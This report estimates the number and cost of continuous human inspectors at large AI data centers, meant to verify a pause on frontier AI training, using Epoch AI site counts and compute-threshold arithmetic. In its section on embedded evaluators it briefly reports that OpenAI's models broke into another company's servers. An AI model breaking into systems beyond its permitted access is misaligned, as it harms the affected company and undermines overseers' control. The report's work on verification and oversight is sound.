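# Headcount and cost of round-the-clock inspectors at the largest AI data centers

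## What continuous inspection of AI data centers means and why it is proposed

Continuous inspection of AI data centers is a proposed way to check whether companies or governments keep a promise to stop or limit the training of powerful AI models. Inspectors from a regulator or an international body would work inside the data centers, with at least one on site at all times. No government is known to do this today. The idea comes from nuclear power, where American regulators station inspectors at plants, and from arms control, where rival states have kept inspectors at each other's factory gates.

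Supporters of continuous inspection start from the physical requirements of training modern AI models. A training run is a long computation that adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model performs well. Developers (the companies that train the models) measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2. A run of that size takes thousands of specialised chips, made by only a handful of firms, in buildings with a very large power supply.

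So the chips leave a trail that software does not. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base a draft treaty on this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They judge that data centers with more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find ones with about 10,000. Those with fewer than about 100 may be quite difficult to find. A government that knows where the large clusters are can send inspectors to check how they are being used.

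How often inspectors must check a data center depends on how quickly it could finish a banned training run. The draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their peak speed, would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. On the same assumptions, 100,000 H100s would cross the upper threshold in a little under three hours and reach 10^26 FLOP, the size above which a 2023 American executive order required developers to report to the government, in about twelve days. Real clusters lose efficiency as they grow, so the actual times would be longer, but probably not by enough to make monthly visits sufficient. An inspector who works only office hours could miss the three-hour run overnight.

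Much of the case for night shifts therefore depends on how large a training run must be before a pause forbids it. Belfield notes that the most capable systems take months to train and use much of a company's computing power. If a pause forbade only runs of that size, a visit every few weeks, together with honest records, might be enough. Under the draft treaty's much lower threshold, such visits would be enough only if inspectors could trust the logs.

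### Visits, residents and continuous coverage

In **periodic visits**, inspectors arrive on a schedule or at short notice, count chips, check records and leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think such visits could start immediately if inspectors were given access. Inspectors would pick a random sample of an operator's declared chips and confirm that each is at its registered location.

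A **resident inspector** is permanently assigned to one site and comes to know its staff and routines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the full-time resident inspectors of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American nuclear safety regulator, as a precedent for AI. However, one resident working 40 hours a week is present for less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours.

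Continuous coverage means that at least one inspector is on site every hour of the year. The cost comes from needing several people to share the job.

Much of the literature uses "continuous" for something cheaper than round-the-clock inspectors. Scher and Thiergart propose "continuous monitoring" by security cameras and perimeter controls where routine visits would be too rare to catch an operator moving chips. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a low-tech route to continuous monitoring in which auditors are embedded in a company with an employee's access to information, which would not require a night shift. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic or surprise inspection as deployable now, but describes physical inspections as labour-intensive and states that they "cannot provide continuous monitoring". That is true of visits, but round-the-clock staff could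 provide it.

Continuous inspection relies on people mostly because the technology that could replace them is not ready. Chips that could prove their location or report what kind of work they are doing would make many inspectors unnecessary, but Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure versions were at least two years away, and a year later Scher and colleagues still expected them to take two to five years. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. Inspectors on site can make sure that the chips stay in place and that nobody tampers with the monitoring instruments, but they cannot tell by looking at a rack whether its chips are training a new model or answering users' questions.

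Scher and Thiergart raise a harder problem for any plan that covers only the largest data centers. Developers are getting better at distributed training, which splits one run across several sites, and a state that wanted to cheat could combine clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each. By the arithmetic above, one such cluster would need nearly eight months for a 10^26 FLOP run. Twenty of them would match a single site of 100,000 chips if the links between them were fast enough. Inspectors at the largest sites would therefore make a violation slower and harder but not impossible. To address this, the draft treaty sets a far lower threshold, requiring every cluster of more than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. It also lets its technical body order countries to consolidate their chips into fewer places.

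Inspectors may also be refused entry. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expects chip users to fear that inspection will expose their data and software to spies and saboteurs. He answers that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. He concedes that states will probably accept less expense for AI verification as long as they rank AI security below nuclear security.

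### Units and the cost equation

Three units describe what inspectors would cover.

A **site** is one or more nearby buildings that contain AI chips and share a hardware owner or facility operator, counted as one data center. A company that runs three halls on one campus and a fourth in another state has two sites. Counting each hall separately would double the inspection cost in this example.

**IT power** is the electrical capacity for computing hardware, in megawatts (MW), excluding cooling and other overhead. Belfield projects that a training run in 2030 might need a data center drawing 5,000 MW, as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply. If cooling and other overhead took a fifth of that, the IT power would be 4,000 MW. Published counts of data centers often use power because outsiders can estimate it. For example, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to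 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, including those not used for AI.

An **H100-equivalent** is a unit of computing capacity equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Scher and colleagues put that at 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. A chip with twice that peak would count as two H100-equivalents.

The yearly cost of continuous coverage then follows from one equation:

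annual cost = (sites × posts per site × relief factor × cost per inspector-year) + equipment + head-office cost not already in the staff rate

- A *post* is one position that must be filled at every hour, whoever fills it.
- The *relief factor* is the number of employees needed to keep one post filled all year, allowing for leave, training and sickness.
- An *inspector-year* is one full-time inspector employed for one year.

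In an invented example, ten sites have two posts each, or 20 posts in total. With a relief factor of 5, they need 100 inspectors. At $200,000 per inspector per year, the staff would cost $20 million a year, excluding equipment. Staff cost is the product of these four numbers, so a 50% error in the site count changes it as much as a 50% error in the cost per inspector.

Head-office cost is easy to count twice. Some agencies publish a **full-cost hourly rate**, the amount they charge per hour of staff work to cover salary, benefits, support and overhead. An inspector-year cost built from such a rate already includes much of the head-office cost, so the estimate should add only what the rate leaves out. Who pays does not change the total. A regulator could recover the money through a **service fee**, which charges a company for the inspection or review hours spent on it, or an **annual fee**,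 which spreads the agency's remaining costs over the companies it regulates. The equation leaves out operators' losses when an inspection interrupts their work.

### How far the proposals have got by December 2026

The most detailed plan for on-site inspectors is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would run it. Inspectors representing both countries would be "physically present at the training facility" to approve each monitored run in writing, and inspectors in general would at first have "ongoing physical access to chips". Neither phrase specifies whether inspectors would be present around the clock. Another provision suggests that verification teams should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours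 from an airport with scheduled international flights, which sounds more like travelling inspectors than a resident staff. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not yet exist. Belfield proposes a more gradual plan, in which companies would file usage reports on their largest data centers and an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would later try out audits and inspections.

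The bill in the United States Congress that comes closest to a pause on AI development is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Sanders's office called it "forthcoming legislation" on 3 September 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that the sponsors introduced it in both houses that month. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set rules. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The summary does not mention inspectors in data centers or any other way for the agency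 to learn that a company had continued training.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, has a better chance of becoming law in some form, and would require less. Crowell & Moring list incident reports, independent audits and ongoing safety assessments among its requirements, along with a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the development or use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Somebody might want to check the chips after such an order, but the provisions they describe do not include on-site inspection. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte.

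Sanders's AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which the U.S. Senate (2026) referred to its commerce committee on 25 March, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safety legislation. LegisLetter's *S. 4214*, a third-party summary, says that the Secretary of Energy could conduct inspections to enforce the moratorium. Those inspectors would be checking for construction, so they would have no obvious reason to stay overnight.

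These bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first. Democrats will then control both houses while President Trump remains in office, and Crowell & Moring calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Companies have moved faster than Congress and taken a different approach. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes such evaluators as independent experts who get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices. The pilots were small. One person from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic probing the systems that monitor its AI agents. Staff from METR and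 Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI after its models had broken into another company's servers. Charnock and colleagues want future assessments to be "continuous", meaning they would have no end date.

The terms for outside evaluators are still loose. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay Accenture directly. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still finalizing contracts with its assessors. Leading AI companies also signed an accord at the White House on 29 September that includes a voluntary promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

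Embedded evaluators would work at the company rather than at each data center, which is better for some purposes. Someone who can read a developer's job schedules and talk to its engineers may learn more about a training run than someone guarding a server hall, and one team could follow work at many sites. Charnock and colleagues suggest that such teams might one day check compliance with commitments to slow development. But evaluators depend on what the company's systems show them, so they cannot easily confirm, as a physical count could, that the records cover every chip. For a pause among cooperative American firms, evaluators at headquarters plus occasional visits to data centers might be enough. The case for round-the-clock inspectors is strongest between governments that expect each other to cheat.

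### Earlier estimates of staff and cost

A brief search found no published estimate of how many inspectors AI data centers would need for continuous coverage or what they would cost. The closest match was an appendix in which Baker compares hypothetical inspections of AI chips with the IAEA's work.

Baker compares the burden of inspecting AI data centers with that of the IAEA's inspections in three ways. The IAEA carried out 2,900 in-field inspections in 2019 and 2020, enough for repeated visits to each large data center, since estimates of their number ran from 100 to 1,000. He then assumes a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, far more than existed, in which a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. To have a 90% chance of catching it, inspectors would need to examine 58,000 to 580,000 randomly chosen chips a year, compared with the roughly 165,000 seals and other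 items that his figures imply for the IAEA. Finally, he estimates lost production at 0.006% of gross world product for AI and 0.002% for nuclear energy. Baker concludes that the burden would be lower than the IAEA's or roughly similar, by which he means less than ten times as large, and warns that the approximations are extremely rough.

Baker's result is encouraging for periodic visits but does not carry over to continuous coverage. Random sampling takes little work because inspectors can learn a lot about a large stock of chips from a few checks. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year at every site, even if the inspector on duty never opens a rack. Baker also gives no headcount or dollar cost, so this report calculates its totals from stated inputs. A reader who doubts an input can replace it and run the equation again.

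## How many large AI data centers there are

The first input to the cost equation is the number of sites. The best public count is a database of large AI data centers kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. On 30 November 2026 the database listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) of IT power, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overhead.

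Epoch's database includes about 48 running AI data centers with at least 100 MW of IT power, 44 of them in the United States. It lists 99 sites in total, but that figure is too high for planning inspections because it includes some small sites and others still under construction. The database covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, so the worldwide number of large running sites is probably higher.

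### How Epoch finds and measures a site

Epoch AI's researchers first learn of most sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, then look at satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county, found a large area of cleared land with new buildings, and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

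Local permits give details that the images don't show. Backup generators run on diesel and pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number and size of the generators planned for the site. Permit files can also contain blueprints and the number of planned buildings.

To estimate power, the researchers usually start from the heat that a site can remove, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat:

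IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units) ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch estimates the capacity of each cooling unit with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, based on the type of cooler and the number and size of its fans. For a building at Google's Omaha site with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, the model gives 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit for the building implies about 212 MW. When Epoch knows how many chips a site holds, it uses a more reliable method, multiplying the chip count by the server power per chip and adding 14% for other computing equipment.

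The Omaha match is closer than usual. Where Epoch could check the cooling model against another reference, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Across all sites, Epoch expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 100 MW probably has between 71 and 140 MW.

Some errors have been much larger. The researchers first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling model does not work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

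Epoch also revises its figures often. Its 6 November ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, put Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at 946 MW, behind Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana at 1,037 MW. By 30 November, Epoch listed Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 MW. The tables below use the newer figure. An Epoch snapshot from shortly before had 96 sites and 15.1 GW, so the change at Colossus 2 accounts for half of the 0.6 GW difference between the two totals.

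The count also depends on how a site is defined. Epoch's rule of thumb is that the buildings of one site lie less than 10 km apart, but the September version of the database lists the Lake Mariner campus twice, once for chips owned by the Emirati company Core42 and once for chips that Anthropic uses. One team of inspectors could probably cover both.

### Sites by size and country

In September Epoch published the IT power of 86 sites over time, with projections for those still growing. The table below counts those sites by size on 30 November 2026 and 31 December 2028. It uses newer figures for Colossus 2, for the largest sites owned by Oracle, Meta and Amazon, and for a Huawei site in China. The counts are cumulative, so a 600 MW site is counted in each of the first three rows.

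| IT power of at least | US, Nov 2026 | China, Nov 2026 | Rest of world, Nov 2026 | **Total, Nov 2026** | US, end 2028 | China, end 2028 | Rest of world, end 2028 | **Total, end 2028** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 57 | 3 | 3 | **63** | 72 | 3 | 6 | **81** |
| 100 MW | 44 | 3 | 1 | **48** | 63 | 3 | 3 | **69** |
| 500 MW | 5 | 0 | 0 | **5** | 18 | 1 | 1 | **20** |
| 1,000 MW | 2 | 0 | 0 | **2** | 8 | 0 | 1 | **9** |

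If construction kept to the September schedule, 70 of the 86 sites were running on 30 November. Two American sites count toward the 100 MW row only if they met that schedule: QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, due to open on 15 November with 448 MW, and Anthropic's part of Lake Mariner, due to grow from 42 to 210 MW at the end of October. If neither was ready by 30 November, the row's total would be 46.

The 70 sites total 15.0 GW, fairly close to the 15.7 GW that Epoch gives for all 99. This suggests the 13 sites added since September, which the table leaves out, are small or unfinished. If the other estimates have not changed, the additions total about 0.7 GW, so at most seven of them can be as large as 100 MW. At least one of the 13, DayOne Kempas, is in Malaysia.

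Errors in Epoch's power estimates could change the number of sites that reach 100 MW by more than the missing sites could. If every site's true power were 1.4 times Epoch's estimate, 58 sites would reach 100 MW. If Epoch had overestimated every site by the same factor, only 42 would. The real range is narrower because errors at different sites should partly cancel, but many of the estimates rely on the same cooling model, so their errors cancel less than independent errors would. At 500 MW, the same test gives a range of three to ten sites.

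The 50 MW row is less reliable than the 100 MW row. Epoch generally includes an American site only if it will have roughly 100 MW when finished, but it accepts smaller sites abroad to make the database less concentrated in the US. It also mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. An American data center with 60 MW and no plans to grow would therefore usually be missing, so the true number above 50 MW must be higher than 63.

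### What a megawatt means in chips

A pause on AI training would limit computation, and power is only a proxy for it. The comparison below of Epoch's power estimates with its estimates of computing capacity shows how good a proxy power is. The first five sites are the largest in the database. The figures for Alibaba's and CoreWeave's sites come from Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch's data with a country for each site.

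| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
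| Horinger, China | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Zhangbei, China | Alibaba | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |
| Dalton, Georgia | CoreWeave | 28 | 32,000 | 1,150 |

The five largest sites have between 790 and 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt. New Carlisle is lowest because Amazon fills it with its own chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's recent ones. The spread is much wider outside the top five. CoreWeave's 28 MW site in Dalton and Alibaba's 169 MW site in Zhangbei have the same estimated computing capacity, but a 100 MW threshold for inspections would cover only Zhangbei.

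The chip estimates are less reliable than the power estimates, because Epoch usually infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. In June, Epoch estimated that Zhangbei had 130,000 H100-equivalents, four times its later estimate.

How many megawatts does a frontier training run need? Take a run of 10^26 operations, the executive order's reporting threshold, and give the developer 90 days. Suppose that each H100 averages 35% of its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, since large clusters lose time to communication and breakdowns. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, so one chip completes

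989 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 operations,

and the run needs about 37,000 chips. At 790 to 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, those chips draw 30 to 47 MW.

Each of these inputs is open to dispute. The next table changes them.

| Assumptions | H100-equivalents needed | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, 90 days, 16-bit, 35% of peak | 37,000 | 30–47 |
| 50% of peak instead of 35% | 26,000 | 21–33 |
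| 8-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit | 18,600 | 15–24 |
| 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of peak | 13,000 | 10–16 |
| 30 days instead of 90 | 111,000 | 90–141 |
| 180 days instead of 90 | 18,600 | 15–24 |
| 10^25 operations instead of 10^26 | 3,700 | 3–5 |

The number format matters most among the technical inputs. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Epoch believes that most frontier training now uses the 8-bit format, so it defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed. Switching from a 16-bit to an 8-bit definition doesn't change the count of H100-equivalents for chips that also double their speed in 8-bit, but it halves the number needed for a given run. The row that combines 8-bit arithmetic with 50% of peak matches the speed behind the treaty draft's estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about twelve days. The 35% figure is an assumption, and a well-run cluster might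 do better.

A training run needs 100 MW only if it must finish in about a month. A developer that wanted to break a pause would presumably accept a slower run, so a 100 MW threshold misses smaller sites where it could be done.

Epoch's data includes 22 running sites with less than 100 MW, and about 19 of them appear to have more than 37,000 H100-equivalents. (Where Epoch gives no chip estimate, the count uses one based on the site's power.) CoreWeave's 42 MW site in Norway has about 51,000. The three that fall short are a 17 MW SpaceXAI cluster in Atlanta, a 33 MW site in Portugal, and Dalton. All three could finish with a few more months or by using faster 8-bit arithmetic.

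The calculation may overstate what these small sites could do in practice, because it assumes every chip works on one run, and data centers normally serve many users at once. A company that used its whole Norwegian site for a secret run would have to move its customers elsewhere, and someone might notice. The same run would take only 2.5% of the chips at Colossus 2, so inspectors there would have a harder job, because the forbidden work could be mixed in with a lot of permitted work.

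### Where proposals set the threshold

Two bills in the House of Representatives define large data centers by their power. H.R. 9183 sets its threshold at 50 MW and H.R. 9340 at 100 MW. If both mean IT power, H.R. 9183 would cover 63 of the sites in Epoch's September data that are now running, and H.R. 9340 would cover 48. Of the 15 sites that only H.R. 9183 would cover, 13 are American.

The number of sites a threshold covers depends somewhat on whether it applies to IT power or to the whole facility's power. Epoch assumes that total power at peak is 1.2 times IT power for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for others. A 100 MW threshold on total power is therefore equivalent to about 71 to 83 MW of IT power. It would cover about 54 running sites, compared with 48 for a 100 MW threshold on IT power. At 50 MW, the counts would be about 66 and 63.

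The 48 sites with at least 100 MW have 91% of the power at the 70 running sites Epoch has documented. Lowering the threshold to 50 MW would raise the share to 98% but add 15 sites to staff. Raising it to 500 MW would leave five sites with 29% of the power. If the purpose is to keep watch over most of the known capacity, 100 MW is a reasonable threshold.

None of these thresholds is low enough to make a forbidden run impossible. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 16 chips, which would use 13 to 20 kilowatts at the densities of the largest sites, several thousand times less than the limit in either bill. Every site in Epoch's database would exceed the 16-chip limit, as would university clusters, company server rooms and small cloud providers that nobody has counted.

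Epoch AI's *AI data centers* mentions a separate database of more than 500 GPU clusters and supercomputers. This gives a rough idea of the scale, though many clusters of a few dozen chips would not appear in it. Staffing all of these sites around the clock would be infeasible, which is presumably one reason the draft includes a provision on consolidating chips.

A threshold between the extremes could be based on the training arithmetic. A 30 MW threshold would cover most American sites able to finish a 10^26 run in 90 days, and it would add only four or five sites to the 63 in the September data. The real number would be much larger, because Epoch does not look systematically for American sites of that size. A limit in chips would also stay useful longer than one in megawatts, because new chips do more with the same electricity. Globaia's totals for the 86 sites imply an average of about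 1,050 H100-equivalents per megawatt in September 2026 and 1,790 in December 2028. At the later average, 37,000 H100-equivalents would need only 21 MW.

Outsiders cannot count chips from aerial or satellite images, which is a drawback of setting the legal limit in chips. A regulator could use electrical power to decide which operators must declare their chips, then apply the limit to the declared numbers.

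### Growth to 2028

If every project finished on schedule, the same 86 sites would have about 35 GW by the end of 2028, more than twice their present power. The number of sites above 100 MW would rise from 48 to 69. Of the 21 additions, 15 would be new sites and six would be existing sites that expand past 100 MW.

The number of very large sites would grow much faster. Sites with at least 500 MW would increase from five to 20, and those with at least 1,000 MW from two to nine. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, now at 369 MW, would be the largest at 2,263 MW. The cost estimate depends on whether a site of that size needs more inspector posts than a 100 MW site, which the next section discusses.

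These projections could be too high. Four sites planned for OpenAI, in New Mexico, Texas, Wisconsin and Michigan, are counted only because Epoch dates them to 31 December 2028. If all four were a day late, the totals would be 65 above 100 MW and 16 above 500 MW. Large projects are sometimes delayed. In September Epoch expected Meta's Prometheus to have 785 MW by the end of October, but a month after that date it had 676 MW. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025.

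The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, is more pessimistic about announced projects. It expects half of all proposals above 100 MW to be built, and half of those to reach their planned power (*Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels*, 2026). That discount would be too harsh for Epoch's list, which includes a planned site only if construction has started and Epoch judges completion likely.

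They could also be too low. Epoch looks only two or three years ahead and adds a project after builders break ground, but the largest sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years. A campus begun in early 2027 could be running by the end of 2028 and is missing from the table. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals above 100 MW worldwide in the first six months of 2026. If half are built, that is 42 sites, twice as many as the table adds by the end of 2028. Uptime's list is not limited to AI, and many of the proposals would open later, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Still, 69 seems a cautious estimate for 2028.

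Plans for particular sites are better evidence for a staffing estimate than trend lines, at least for the next two years. The IT power of the largest single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, and extending Epoch's trend line gives a record of about 4,700 MW in May 2028. No site that Epoch tracks is planned to reach half of that. The current record is 1,246 MW, already below the roughly 1,400 MW on the trend.

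### China and the sites nobody has listed

Only three of the 86 sites are in China, fewer than in several American states, but China may have other large AI data centers that Epoch has not identified. Much of Epoch's method depends on documents that American local governments put online, and Epoch warns that permits elsewhere may not be available. Images of Chinese sites are also harder to interpret, because the substations are often inside a building.

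A lot can still be learned from images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses them to follow a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia building by building. Epoch judged that one building was in use because cars were parked in front and blurred colours over its cooling fans showed that the blades were turning. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch expects 351 MW and 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. A report that the campus might grow to 50 buildings is unconfirmed.

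Epoch's September figures put Horinger at 242 MW for July, so the later estimate is 30% lower. Revisions of that size are likely to continue because there are few permits in China to check the estimates against.

In early November, Epoch calculated that Horinger had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The share is about 5.5% after the upward revision of Colossus 2. Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest, and Nvidia's best cannot legally be sold in China, so a Chinese developer needs more electricity for the same run. The 37,000 H100-equivalents calculated above would need about 78 MW at Horinger's density. A power threshold therefore catches Chinese sites at a lower level of capability than American ones. This might complicate a treaty negotiation, since China could fairly object that a limit in megawatts is stricter for its companies.

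Epoch expects a Chinese campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, which it links to ByteDance, to grow from 221 to 700 MW by September 2027. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites a Bloomberg report of another site in Ulanqab, of roughly 1 GW, for the AI company DeepSeek, which might begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. Bloomberg's sources are unnamed, and the table does not include this site. If the report is right and the site is finished by the end of 2028, China would have two sites above 500 MW instead of one.

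Epoch estimates how much of the world's AI compute its sites cover by comparing their capacity with estimates of all the AI chips sold. In September it put its coverage at 44%, across 86 sites. On 3 December it put it at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Dividing the 99 sites by 0.46 would give about 215 large AI data centers worldwide, but only if the sites Epoch is missing have as much compute on average as those it covers.

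That calculation gives inconsistent answers when applied to Epoch's successive figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's stock of AI chips in late 2025, which implies 87 sites worldwide. The September figures imply 195 and the December ones 215. The answer keeps rising partly because companies keep building, but mostly because Epoch started with the largest sites and has added smaller ones in each round. Some of the 99 sites are not running yet, which distorts the ratio further.

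The share covered is a share of chips, and the missing chips could be in a few large buildings or many small ones. At an average of 1,050 H100-equivalents per megawatt, Epoch's 15.7 GW corresponds to about 16.5 million H100-equivalents. If that is 46% of the total, about 19 million are elsewhere. They would fill about 37 sites of 500 MW, 185 sites of 100 MW, or more than 900 sites of 20 MW. Inspectors working to a 100 MW threshold would never visit the 20 MW sites.

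The known sites give a rough estimate of how many are missing. The 48 known sites above 100 MW average 284 MW, or about 300,000 H100-equivalents each. If the missing 19 million H100-equivalents were all in sites of that size, there would be about 65 more sites, for a worldwide total of 113. If half were, the total would be about 80. The share in large sites is a guess, and the total could exceed 113 because the confidence interval on Epoch's coverage is wide. It would also be higher if many of the missing sites are Chinese, with fewer H100-equivalents per megawatt.

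The count is less uncertain for an American programme, because Epoch began with American sites and has better documents for them. Forty-four sites at 100 MW is a sound starting figure, and the latest additions bring it to perhaps 50. A worldwide programme should budget for about 80 sites and expect to revise that number after the first declarations.

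## What inspectors would do, and how many people one post takes

The number of inspectors a site needs depends on what they would do there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs: confirming that declared computing is what the operator claims, and confirming that the operator has not left out any large-scale computing. People on site are better at finding undeclared machines than at checking declared work, which takes code, measurements and specialists. Someone with a floor plan and a list of serial numbers can find an extra rack.

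### Duties on site

The work starts with a count. Each AI chip has a unique identifier, and Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors compare the identifiers in the building with those in a central registry. At the September average of 1,050 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a 100 MW site holds about 105,000. If these were all H100s and an inspector could check 20 an hour, a full count would take 5,250 hours, or about three and a half years of one person's work. So inspectors would probably count everything once, with extra help, and check random samples after that. The sample that gives a 95% chance of noticing that 1% of the chips have gone is

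ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298 chips,

which takes 15 hours at the same speed. One percent is about 1,050 chips. A run of 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's upper limit, needs only about 370 chips for 90 days, and to notice the loss of so few, inspectors would have to check about 850 chips, or 42 hours' work. The speed is a guess, but even at half of it one person could check a sample of that size every month.

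Inspectors would also have to watch what enters and leaves. Scher and Thiergart propose gates that the inspectors and the operator monitor jointly, a method from START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. Operators replace failed hardware all the time, so most of the work would be matching each broken chip that leaves with the replacement that arrives. An operator could schedule deliveries for weekday mornings, but some repairs can't wait until then.

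Inside the halls, inspectors would probably install their own cameras. Scher and Thiergart want the cameras to point at the chips, so that nobody can add, remove or swap one, or change the network connections, without being recorded. Tamper-evident seals on racks and instruments do a similar job more cheaply. A broken seal proves only that somebody opened the cabinet, so an inspector has to inspect each one in person and find out what happened.

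Inspectors would search for undeclared rooms partly by comparing the building with its plans. They could also use electricity meters to look for power that enters the site but doesn't reach a declared hall. But if the meters at a 100 MW site were off by 1%, the missing megawatt could run about 1,050 H100-equivalents, enough to finish a 10^24 FLOP run in about 32 days. Inspectors would therefore also have to walk through the plant rooms, offices and storage areas from time to time.

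Power and network records also help inspectors check declared work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists what cloud companies already record for billing and other commercial purposes, including chip-hours used, chip type, power draw and network traffic. An inspector can compare these records with readings from independent meters, but can't tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by power readings alone. Monitoring network traffic leaving a site also makes it harder to smuggle out a model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces.

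Checking samples of the computing work is much harder. In partial re-running, the operator keeps a register of every job, inspectors pick some of the jobs, and a data center that both sides trust repeats part of each one to confirm that the results match. This requires access to code, which Scher and Thiergart think could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training facility. Unless the treaty's technical body approved a secure link, the re-running would have to happen on site, in a small cluster that both sides had secured. The cluster would be one more locked room for inspectors to guard at night. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the problems still to solve.

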